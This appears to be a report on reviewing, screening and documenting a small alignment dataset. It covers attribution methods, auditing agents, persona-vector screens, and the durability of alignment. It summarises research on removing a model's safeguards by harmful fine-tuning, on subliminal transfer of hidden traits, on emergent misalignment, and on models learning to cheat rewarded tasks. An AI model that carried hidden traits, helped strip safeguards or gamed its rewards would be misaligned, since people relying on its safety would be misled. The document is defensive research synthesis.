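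Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the results on small models trained from scratch. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They also counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test contained it. For the best method, the share ranged from 86% for one grammatical pattern to 30% for another, and it was at most 35% for facts. On the 30% pattern, an ordinary keyword search was right every time. Many of the high-scoring sentences that didn't contain the pattern were still related to it.

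Attribution is harder when many documents contain the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models on invented facts, so they knew which documents the models had learned each fact from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact came from a single document, but fewer than 10% when each came from 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

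Part of the problem is that standard attribution methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens express the fact. The usual loss also gives a token with predicted probability p a weight of 1 − p, so a key word that the model predicts with 99% confidence gets a weight of only 0.01. Removing that weighting and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. An alignment dataset repeats each principle on purpose, so a developer who uses attribution should make both corrections.

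Influence scores are more useful for ranking examples than for finding every cause. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad advice with the highest scores, misalignment fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. So the advice that looked most harmful did not always do the most to misalign the model, and a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake as the classifier.

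The scores also depend on the model. Scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. The developer should compute scores on the model that will be trained and average them over several seeds, because *f-INE* (2025) reports that common methods give inconsistent scores when the order of the data changes.

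*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a much more accurate method for small training jobs. It fixes the seed and the order of the data, then works backward through every training step to calculate how each example affected the result. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing a random 1% of the instruction data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data.

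Each measurement takes about as much compute as three to five training runs. Scoring all 1,000 invented examples against 50 separate test answers would take as much as 150 to 250 runs, but scoring them against the average of the 50 would take only three to five for each seed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes approximations that need less compute, so far tested on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

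Most of these attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group of examples by summing the effects of removing each one, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains. They therefore can't represent a fault that arises only when two groups are present together. The developer can use attribution to choose which examples to reread or which groups to leave out, but should confirm the result by retraining.

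### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a dataset and the model trained on it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training. The agent could read examples, question both versions of the model and run tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools.

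| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught, no false alarms | Harmful jobs caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard harmfulness test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harmfulness test adapted to the dataset | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
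| The dataset and questions, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The dataset was the most useful single source, because the agent could use it to decide what to test. Pooling ten audits helped a great deal, which suggests that the agent often focuses on the wrong detail in a single audit. Each set of single-agent tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm. Allowing that one false alarm raised the detection rate with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%, so a single audit can change the exact figures a lot.

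A clean audit is weak evidence of safety. If 5% of the datasets an agent checks are harmful, then at the detection and false-alarm rates for all tools, an alarm would raise the probability that a dataset is harmful to about 75%, but no alarm would lower it only to 2.3%. The agent caught subliminal learning less often than any other kind of attack.

Some of the agent's false alarms were useful. It detected that harmless training had slightly weakened a model's refusals, which a developer would want to know even if nobody had intended it. But comparing the trained model with the original would reveal less in the invented case, because Egler and colleagues started from models with safety training, while a purely pretrained model may already comply with harmful requests.

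### Screening for traits the developer can name

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Researchers usually find one by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. A developer can then score each training example before any training:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

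Here v is the persona vector, a is the model's activity, x is the prompt, y is the response in the dataset, and y′ is the response the model itself would have written. A high score means the example would pull the model toward the trait. A faster version, the vector filter, scores only the model's activity on y.

In Kowal and colleagues' test on 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the situations in which the trait would appear. They were less reliable when the data differed greatly from those situations, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among mistaken solutions to math problems.

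Their most relevant test used a pretrained model and human-written conversations. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The filter ranks examples without labeling any as bad, so the false-alarm rate depends on how far down the list a person reads.

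The developer needs access to the model's weights, as with an openly available model, but the model doesn't need to be post-trained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors extracted early in Olmo 3's pretraining still changed the behavior of the finished assistant.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use a model's internal activity to judge a dataset as a whole. They average the original model's activity over the examples, add a multiple of that average to the model's activity as it answers test questions, and check whether the answers change. They tried this on datasets with hidden preferences that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o had detected. For one dataset, the method predicted that the model would name pandas as its favorite animal 25.8% of the time, and training raised the actual rate from 13.4% to 30.0%. For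 Ronald Reagan as favorite leader, it predicted 22.0%, but the actual rate rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted an increase, but the rate fell sharply.

These predictions may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result. They haven't tested the method on mixtures of biased and ordinary data. The method took about a fifth of the processor time of training, which matters for a large dataset but saves only a few hours on a set of 1,000. More fundamentally, all these screens require someone to think of the trait first.

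### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues developed a method called STIFLE to find subliminal traits without knowing in advance what they are. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher model. The developer trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each dataset and records how its weights change. The skills learned vary by task, but a trait of the teacher should appear in every set of weight changes at about the same strength.

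Skills cause larger changes than the trait, so a simple average would mostly reflect the skills. STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. For example, if the changes average 10 units along a skill, with a variance of 25, and 1 unit along the trait, with a variance of 0.01, dividing gives 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait. In matrix form, the estimated direction is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes.

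The developer exaggerates the direction and talks to the resulting model to learn what the direction means. With enough exaggeration, models that had picked up a preference for an animal began mentioning that animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and had little effect on how well the models did their tasks.

The tests covered ten tasks with 10,000 examples each, but they used only one 7-billion-parameter model and small adapters, and tested only preferences for animals. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a way to screen rather than a certificate. They report no false-alarm rate. They also assume that the trait appears consistently across tasks, and leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to later work.

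If one model wrote all the responses in the invented dataset, the developer could use it to generate nine more datasets on unrelated tasks. Nobody would need to review these, because the models trained on them would never be released. If people wrote all the responses, the developer couldn't use STIFLE, because there would be no teacher model to investigate.

### When a model checks a model's work

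A model that reviews data may share the faults of the model that wrote the data. If both learned to treat flattery as politeness, the reviewer will approve flattering answers. Egler and colleagues' results don't settle how serious this is, because their agent came from Anthropic and the models it audited came from OpenAI. A reviewer from a different developer is safer, but it may have learned from much of the same web text. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the alignment scores given by a Qwen judge and an OpenAI judge, but two judges that agree can both be wrong.

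The developer can measure this overlap with the 50 faulty examples planted to test human readers. Suppose the readers miss ten and a model misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, about four examples would be missed by both. If nine are missed by both, the model adds little to the human review. The developer can also compare two models this way. The larger one isn't necessarily better, since Ye and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at predicting the side effects of training data.

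Even a good automated reviewer should only flag examples for people to reconsider, because a model that selects examples can pass on its own preferences.

### An order of work

For the invented dataset, the developer could combine the checks as follows.

1. People read every example before seeing any automated result, so that a clean score doesn't make them less careful. They can judge whether advice is right and whether its reasons are sound, which no persona vector measures.
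2. A model from a different developer than the one that wrote the responses reads the whole set, and persona vectors rank the examples for traits such as flattery and dishonesty. People reread the 50 most suspicious examples, which takes about four and a half hours. This step can catch rare faults that tired readers passed over.
3. If a model wrote the responses, the developer runs STIFLE to look for traits that leave no sign in the text.
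4. The developer fixes the contents of the dataset and trains on the full mixture with 12 seeds. The tests cover topics left out of training, several system prompts, and any names or phrases that appear unusually often with one kind of conduct. Training can reveal effects of the whole set that neither readers nor screens predicted, but only if the tests provoke them.
5. An auditing agent examines the dataset and the trained models in at least ten separate audits. It can devise tests that the developer didn't think of.
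6. If the tests or audits find a problem, the developer leaves out groups to locate its source, and people reread the groups that matter.
7. After any correction, people reread the changed examples, and the developer repeats the training and tests with the new version.

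## Whether alignment from a small dataset survives later fine-tuning

Attackers can undo a model's alignment deliberately through later training, and customers or the developer can do so by accident. Alignment from a small dataset has not been shown to withstand an attacker who has the model's weights. Accidental damage is easier to limit and often takes little effort to repair. Alignment has also survived some later training by developers.

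### Deliberate removal of safeguards

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, including kinds absent from the ten examples. The researchers concluded that the training had removed safeguards and exposed behavior the models already had. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) puts the cost of fine-tuning the OpenAI model at less than $0.20.

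Those models are long out of date, but models with openly available weights are still vulnerable. *TamperBench* (2026) runs a common set of attacks against open models and their defenses, and it found that defenses added during alignment mostly failed. It also cites an assessment that inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred. Post-training does not reliably make a model harder to attack either, since the difference in vulnerability between pretrained and post-trained versions went in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

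A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can screen customers' data and test the results. Screening alone is not enough, because the 2023 researchers also broke safeguards with 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag. OpenAI is now closing its service. A May 8, 2026 update to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announces that new users can no longer join. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The closure removes one route for attackers, but Stanford HAI listed five other large companies that offered fine-tuning or planned to, and anyone can fine-tune an open model without asking a company.

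The developer in the invented case should assume that someone will remove the safeguards if it releases the weights. It should therefore decide whether to release them based on what the model could do without the safeguards.

### Elasticity and the two springs

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compression program, which needs fewer bits for text it predicts well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it mainly compresses the data that makes up most of its training.

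Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a small amount of new data. The theorem compares how much the model's compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows:

change on D₂ ÷ change on D₁ ≈ constant × |D₁| ÷ |D₂|

where |D| is the amount of data. The change on each dataset is therefore inversely proportional to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and a spring ten times as stiff stretches a tenth as far. The size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model corresponds to the stretch.

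In the invented case, |D₁| ÷ |D₂| would be about eight million, the ratio given earlier. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, and fine-tuning happens after the other training. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, but an attacker's examples directly oppose the alignment data. Ji and colleagues say the main weakness of their theory is another assumption, about how probability is spread over possible texts.

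The direction of the change is also unclear. The paper defines its measure so that a higher value means better compression, but then interprets a rise as deterioration. The theorem therefore supports the claim about the relative size of the two changes better than it supports the claim that alignment gets worse.

### More safe examples and a faster fall

To test for elasticity, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers. They then trained each model on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe answers and had another model score its safety.

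The models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used positive movie reviews in place of safe answers and negative ones in place of unsafe answers. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so it isn't limited to good behavior.

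This seems to contradict the spring analogy, in which ten times as much alignment data should make a spring ten times as stiff, but the theorem doesn't imply that alignment from a larger dataset lasts longer. It gives only the ratio between two changes. In the paper's derivation, the change that each new example causes on the alignment data depends on the amount of pretraining data and hardly at all on the amount of alignment data. Adding safe examples lowers the ratio because the model's fit to the pretraining data becomes easier to disturb.

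The theorem doesn't predict a faster fall either. Ji and colleagues explain the fall by saying that more safe training takes a model further from its pretrained behavior, so it pulls back harder, like a spring stretched further. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also applies only when the new data are a tiny fraction of the alignment data, but some models in the experiment trained on twice as many unsafe answers as safe ones.

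More data of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to make alignment more durable. Other researchers later found evidence for this. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safe answers for different numbers of steps and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original safety level however long the safe training had lasted. Models with more safe training were still safer until someone trained them to be unsafe, so this isn't a reason to use fewer examples. But a developer who expands a dataset from 1,000 examples to 10,000 similar ones shouldn't expect the alignment to last longer.

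### Why narrow training is easier to undo

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what happens in each training step. Supervised fine-tuning makes the words in the training response more probable and takes that probability from the words that are currently most probable. If an aligned model always starts its refusals with the same word, that word loses a lot of probability when the model trains on something else, whereas if the model has many ways to begin, each loses only a little.

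They call this loss the rebound force, and the pull of the new training data the driving force. In the simplest version, which looks at a single word and ignores similarities between words:

change in s ∝ s(1 − s) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −s × Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) × Σbᵢ²

drive = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) × pᵢ

Here s is the probability that the model gives an aligned response. The probability of word i is aᵢ in aligned responses and bᵢ in unaligned ones, and pᵢ is its share of the new training data. The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned responses are. It is 1 if they all use the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely.

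For example, suppose s is 0.9, unaligned responses have 20 equally likely openings, and the new data are unrelated to safety, so the driving force is zero. If aligned responses have one opening, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about −0.9. With ten equally likely openings, it is about −0.09, so the model loses its alignment about a tenth as fast at that point.

To test the prediction, the researchers built four safety datasets from the same harmful prompts.

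| Dataset, from narrowest to most varied | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | The same refusal sentence every time |
| Diversified template | One of ten refusal sentences, chosen at random |
| Standard | A separate answer to each prompt, written by a Qwen model |
| Style-diversified | The standard answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or technical |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on each dataset, then trained the models further on either unsafe answers or Alpaca's general instructions. Models with more varied safety training reached higher safety levels. Among models at the same safety level, those trained on narrower data lost safety faster with both kinds of later training, so a higher starting point can't explain the difference.

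The experiment doesn't show how well safety lasts in new situations, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. The standard answers were more varied than the templates, but they could also address each request, so the comparison between one refusal sentence and ten best isolates the effect of variety. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size. They describe the results as consistent with their theory and say it is unclear whether the theory holds for industrial-scale training.

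Even so, the finding is encouraging for small datasets, because a set of 1,000 examples can be varied. The developer in the invented case could measure how varied its 200 refusals are by finding the share that use each opening and adding up the squares of those shares. A lower sum means more variety. If 150 refusals begin the same way and the other 50 are all different, the sum is 0.56. If 20 openings appear ten times each, it is 0.05. This check is rough because it measures the data, not the model, and ten ways of saying "sorry" don't add new reasons or situations. Variety also slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

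### What remains after alignment seems to be gone

A model can return to its old behavior and still retain traces of its alignment training. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back where it started. They then measured the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to the original safe answers, where values closer to zero mean higher probability. In one run, the value was −1.38 for a model with no safety training, −1.15 for one with 128 steps of it, and −1.04 for one with 1,024 steps.

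When the researchers retrained these models on the safe answers, those that had received more safety training earlier recovered faster. A tendency to return to pretrained behavior can't explain this on its own, because when the retraining began, all the models were behaving about as safely as before.

Misaligned models showed the same pattern. A little good training quickly corrected them, but they became misaligned again after a little bad training. A developer who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model therefore can't tell from its behavior alone how easily it might become misaligned again.

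### Ordinary tasks that weaken safety

Customers can damage a model's alignment by fine-tuning it on harmless examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. They started with 15,000 harmless instructions and calculated each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the model. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

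| Examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful prompts answered, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful prompts answered, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as the elasticity account would predict. Many of these examples asked for very short answers, such as a category label, while the aligned models tended to write at length. Reading an invoice number off a page also requires only a very short answer.

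But short answers in the training data are not a reliable sign that fine-tuning will make a model less safe. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks. The Llama model became least safe after training on grade-school math and programming, and stayed safer after training on multiple-choice questions. Higher learning rates usually improved task performance but did more damage to safety, so a customer who adjusts the settings only for accuracy may make the model less safe without noticing.

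The usual remedy is to mix some safety examples into the customer's data. The researchers added one for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in all, from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
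| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than adding none. BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe answers, so the random samples probably included examples of the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent. One person could have reviewed the hundred or so examples added to each task in less than a day. This is one of the clearest cases for full review, because fewer than a hundred unread examples can do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones.

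DataRx is a method for choosing the examples that correct a model's current weaknesses. It measures how closely the model's internal activity on a response resembles its activity on known refusals, and subtracts the resemblance to known harmful answers. Each candidate is then scored as follows:

score = refusal measure of the dataset's answer − refusal measure of the model's own answer

A high score means the model would not yet refuse the request the way the dataset's answer does. The method considers only harmful requests with refusals, so part of its advantage over random sampling comes from leaving out all other examples. The size of that part can be roughly judged from the table, where simply balancing refusals by type of harm cut Llama's unsafe rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, and DataRx cut it to 13.7%.

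Accuracy on the customer's task usually changed by no more than about two percentage points. But in tests with the math task, safer models generally refused more harmless requests, so the safety examples a developer gives customers should include some harmless requests.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Very little data may be enough to repair a model's alignment after harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on a single safe example, a refusal to explain how to get around security checks.

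| Model | Harmful prompts answered at the start | After harmful training | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers used OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4.1 to write database queries, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.4%. Training it on ten safe examples, the fewest the service accepted, brought the rate back to 0%, and the model kept almost all of its new skill. In the open models, adding more safe examples barely improved safety but reduced performance on the task.

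The researchers used an algorithm to pick the example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. With an older Llama model, a general refusal cut harmful answers from 95.2% to zero, but a refusal to help with malware cut them only to 16.4%. The training step from one general refusal pointed in nearly the same direction as the average step from all 256 examples. If most refusals change a model in about the same way, training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

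The models had all been through extensive post-training, and the safe example probably reactivated what they had learned there, so this result doesn't mean that one example can align a model. In the invented case, the reviewed dataset is the only alignment training, and nobody has tested whether one example could restore what a model had learned from a set of 1,000.

The study tested harmful prompts and ordinary tasks, but not harmless requests that look harmful. All three open models ended up answering fewer harmful prompts than they had at the start, so they may have become too ready to refuse. Refusing is also a small part of good conduct, and training on one refusal is unlikely to restore subtler behavior, such as giving honest advice to someone who wants flattery.

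The repair helps a company that fine-tunes models for customers, or a customer who wants a safe model. It does not protect against an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker has no reason to apply it.

### The developer's own later training

A developer may align a model with a small dataset and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the earlier alignment survives this, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. After that, one had the same general fine-tuning, one was trained on high-quality chats about avoiding harm, and one was trained on chats about the model's values.

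All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. Those with document training started out better aligned and kept their advantage, and their alignment continued to improve.

But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the earlier training. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the later training rewarded something else, such as passing software tests by any means. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

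The training whose effects persisted also used a lot of data. In related experiments, the fictional stories alone came to about 30 million tokens, which would take one person nearly 1,600 hours to read once. The set of chats is closer to a size people could review, but every version trained on the special chats had also trained on the documents. The results therefore don't show whether the effects of a small set of chats would have lasted without the documents.

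The developer in the invented case can reduce the risk by training skills such as coding before the alignment training, or by mixing the reviewed examples into the skills training. If later training is unavoidable, the developer should repeat the alignment tests afterward and keep the reviewed examples ready for another round. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would relearn those examples faster than it did the first time.

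### Durability from pretraining

If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, the most durable safeguards may be built into pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models pretrained on text from which unwanted material had been filtered. They resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, 400 times as much text as the invented dataset contains. They withstood the attacks better than the alternatives in all cases but one, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't undo the filtering either. The researchers ran these tests themselves, but used more steps and examples than any earlier study in their comparison.

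Training a model to refuse requests leaves dangerous knowledge in it, which further training can expose. If the developer instead filters that knowledge out of the training data, an attacker has to find the text and train the model on it. But filtering works best for subjects that a developer can define and remove. Honesty isn't such a subject, and a model can't learn to recognize blackmail from text that never mentions it.

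Developers can also add text that shows AI systems behaving well. Ji and colleagues' theory suggests that the effects of a large amount would be harder to undo, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's 230,000 documents of this kind, described earlier, made little difference in realistic tests.

Nobody could fully review data on this scale. One person would need nearly 18,000 hours to read OpenAI's documents once, and about 310 million hours to read a 5.9-trillion-token pretraining set like Olmo 3's. People can read a filter's rules and check a sample of what it removed and kept, but they can't read every document. A developer who wants more durable safeguards therefore has to rely partly on text that nobody has read.

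### Testing durability before release

The developer of the invented dataset could measure accidental damage directly by fine-tuning copies of the finished model on three ordinary tasks, such as reading invoices, solving math problems and writing code. It could train on each task at a low and a high learning rate, both with and without a few reviewed safety examples mixed in. Repeating every combination with three random seeds would take 36 short training runs.

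After each fine-tuning run, the developer should repeat the original alignment tests, including harmless requests that look harmful. With 1,000 harmful prompts, a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5% would be well outside the margin of error on the difference, which is about 1.6 points.

The same runs can show whether varying the wording of refusals helps. The developer could prepare a second version of the dataset in which every refusal uses the same sentence, train a model on each version, and see which model loses its safety faster on the invoice task. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that safety would last longer with the varied version, but they didn't test a dataset in which most examples teach something other than refusal. Both models have to start out equally safe. Otherwise, the safer one may seem to decline faster only because it had more safety to lose.

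## Documenting the dataset so that outsiders can check it

Outsiders can check how a dataset was reviewed and tested only if the developer keeps records during the work, because nobody can reliably reconstruct months later who wrote an example or why a reader objected to it. Without those records, even a developer that reviewed and tested its dataset thoroughly can only ask customers to take its word for it.

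### What a datasheet covers

The usual way to document a dataset is with a datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists preprocessing, labeling, distribution and maintenance as datasheet topics.

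*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that the most complete section in the documentation of public datasets was the one on uses, followed by the one on motivation. The sections on collection and processing were the least complete, and many dataset makers gave no information there. An outsider needs those sections to learn who wrote the examples and what the reviewers changed.

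Even a complete datasheet isn't enough to check a review, because it describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't record a decision on each example. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards for Better Security* (2025) also points out that the datasheet standard covers maintenance but doesn't specifically address security. A developer could follow the standard without saying who could change the file after the review.

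### A sample record

The developer in the invented case needs one record for the whole dataset and one entry for each example. The record might look like this, though all figures are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Teaching a pretrained model to answer questions and behave well; unsuitable as a test set |
| Contents | 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens: 400 ordinary requests, 200 harmful, 200 harmless that look harmful, 100 longer conversations, 100 tasks with tools |
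| Authorship | Ten contractors, 100 examples each; all signed a statement that they used no chatbot |
| Selection | Two employees chose the situations; no model selected or ranked examples |
| Standard | Version 3, attached with both earlier versions and the reason for each change |
| First verdicts | Reader A flagged 240 examples and reader B 160, including 100 that both flagged |
| Final decisions | 800 kept as written, 120 corrected, 80 replaced |
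| Planted faults | 50 in addition to the 1,000; reader A caught 40 and reader B 37; all deleted before training |
| Final file | Name, size, date and hash |
| Starting model | Name, version, original publisher and hash of the weights |
| Training | All weights, eight passes; learning rate, batch size, seed, order of examples, system prompts and software versions |
| Known gaps | English only; few conversations of more than ten turns |

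The first verdicts matter as much as the final decisions. These two readers agreed on 800 examples, but both left most examples unchanged, so they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.38. An outsider can calculate kappa from the separate verdicts. If the developer had kept only the final decisions, nobody could tell how often the readers had disagreed.

The documentation should include the training settings because a model can learn different things from the same file under different settings, as the experiments with number lists showed.

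Here is an entry for one of the invented examples.

| Field | Example 417 |
|---|---|
| Writer and date | W4, March 3 |
| Situation | Harmful request, implied purpose, single message |
| Prompt | The user wants to quiet a neighbor's dog by putting something in its food |
| Principle | 12: do not help anyone secretly drug a person or animal |
| Reader A | Keep |
| Reader B | Correct: the reply refuses, but names a sedative and a dose |
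| Decision | Correct; A agreed after discussion |
| Change | Editor E2 removed the drug and the dose, and added lawful ways to deal with barking |
| Reread | Reader C approved the new text on April 9 |
| Texts | Original and final versions, each with its hash |

Keeping the original text of a corrected example lets outsiders judge whether the correction was needed and whether it went far enough. Identifying writers by codes such as W4 protects their names but still lets an auditor find everything one person wrote, which is essential if a reader discovers a planted example.

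A developer that publishes a hash of the dataset before training can't later swap in a cleaner file and present it as the one its reviewers approved, though the hash can't be used to judge the quality of the data.

Publishing a separate hash for each example would also let the developer show a customer one example and prove that it was in the reviewed file, without releasing the other 999. The developer would have to attach a random string to each example before hashing it, since otherwise anyone could guess an example and check its hash against the published list.

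A dishonest developer could still make up the entries, though false records can be hard to keep consistent. If the log showed that reader A finished the whole dataset in ten hours, A would have had to read about 940 words a minute, roughly four times the average speed. An outsider could also reread 100 random examples, which would take about nine hours. If all 100 met the standard, the outsider could be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the 1,000 failed it.

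### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require developers to publish some information about their training data, including alignment data, but neither requires anything close to the record above.

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content on an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies that the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But to protect trade secrets, providers don't have to identify individual items or give the exact mix of sources. They report the total amount of text across all stages only as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so the invented dataset would fall in the same range as one 1,300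 times its size.

The template is more informative about synthetic data. Providers must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and describe any other models that did. This matters for subliminal learning because the risk depends on which model wrote the data.

A company that modifies someone else's model must publish its own summary only if the change is large enough to make the company the provider of a new model. That summary covers only the data used for the modification. Fine-tuning on 750,000 tokens may well be too small a change to count, so the developer in the invented case might not have to publish anything in the EU.

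The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026. The office checks whether providers have filled in the summary template properly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether they used particular content. Even strict enforcement therefore wouldn't confirm that a model was trained on a given alignment dataset.

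California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning (Proskauer, 2024). The documentation must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning and any use of synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no exemption for small companies, and it requires a new disclosure when fine-tuning materially changes a system's performance.

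If Californians could use the invented model, its developer would therefore have to disclose that it fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples, but it wouldn't have to publish the examples, the standard or the readers' verdicts.

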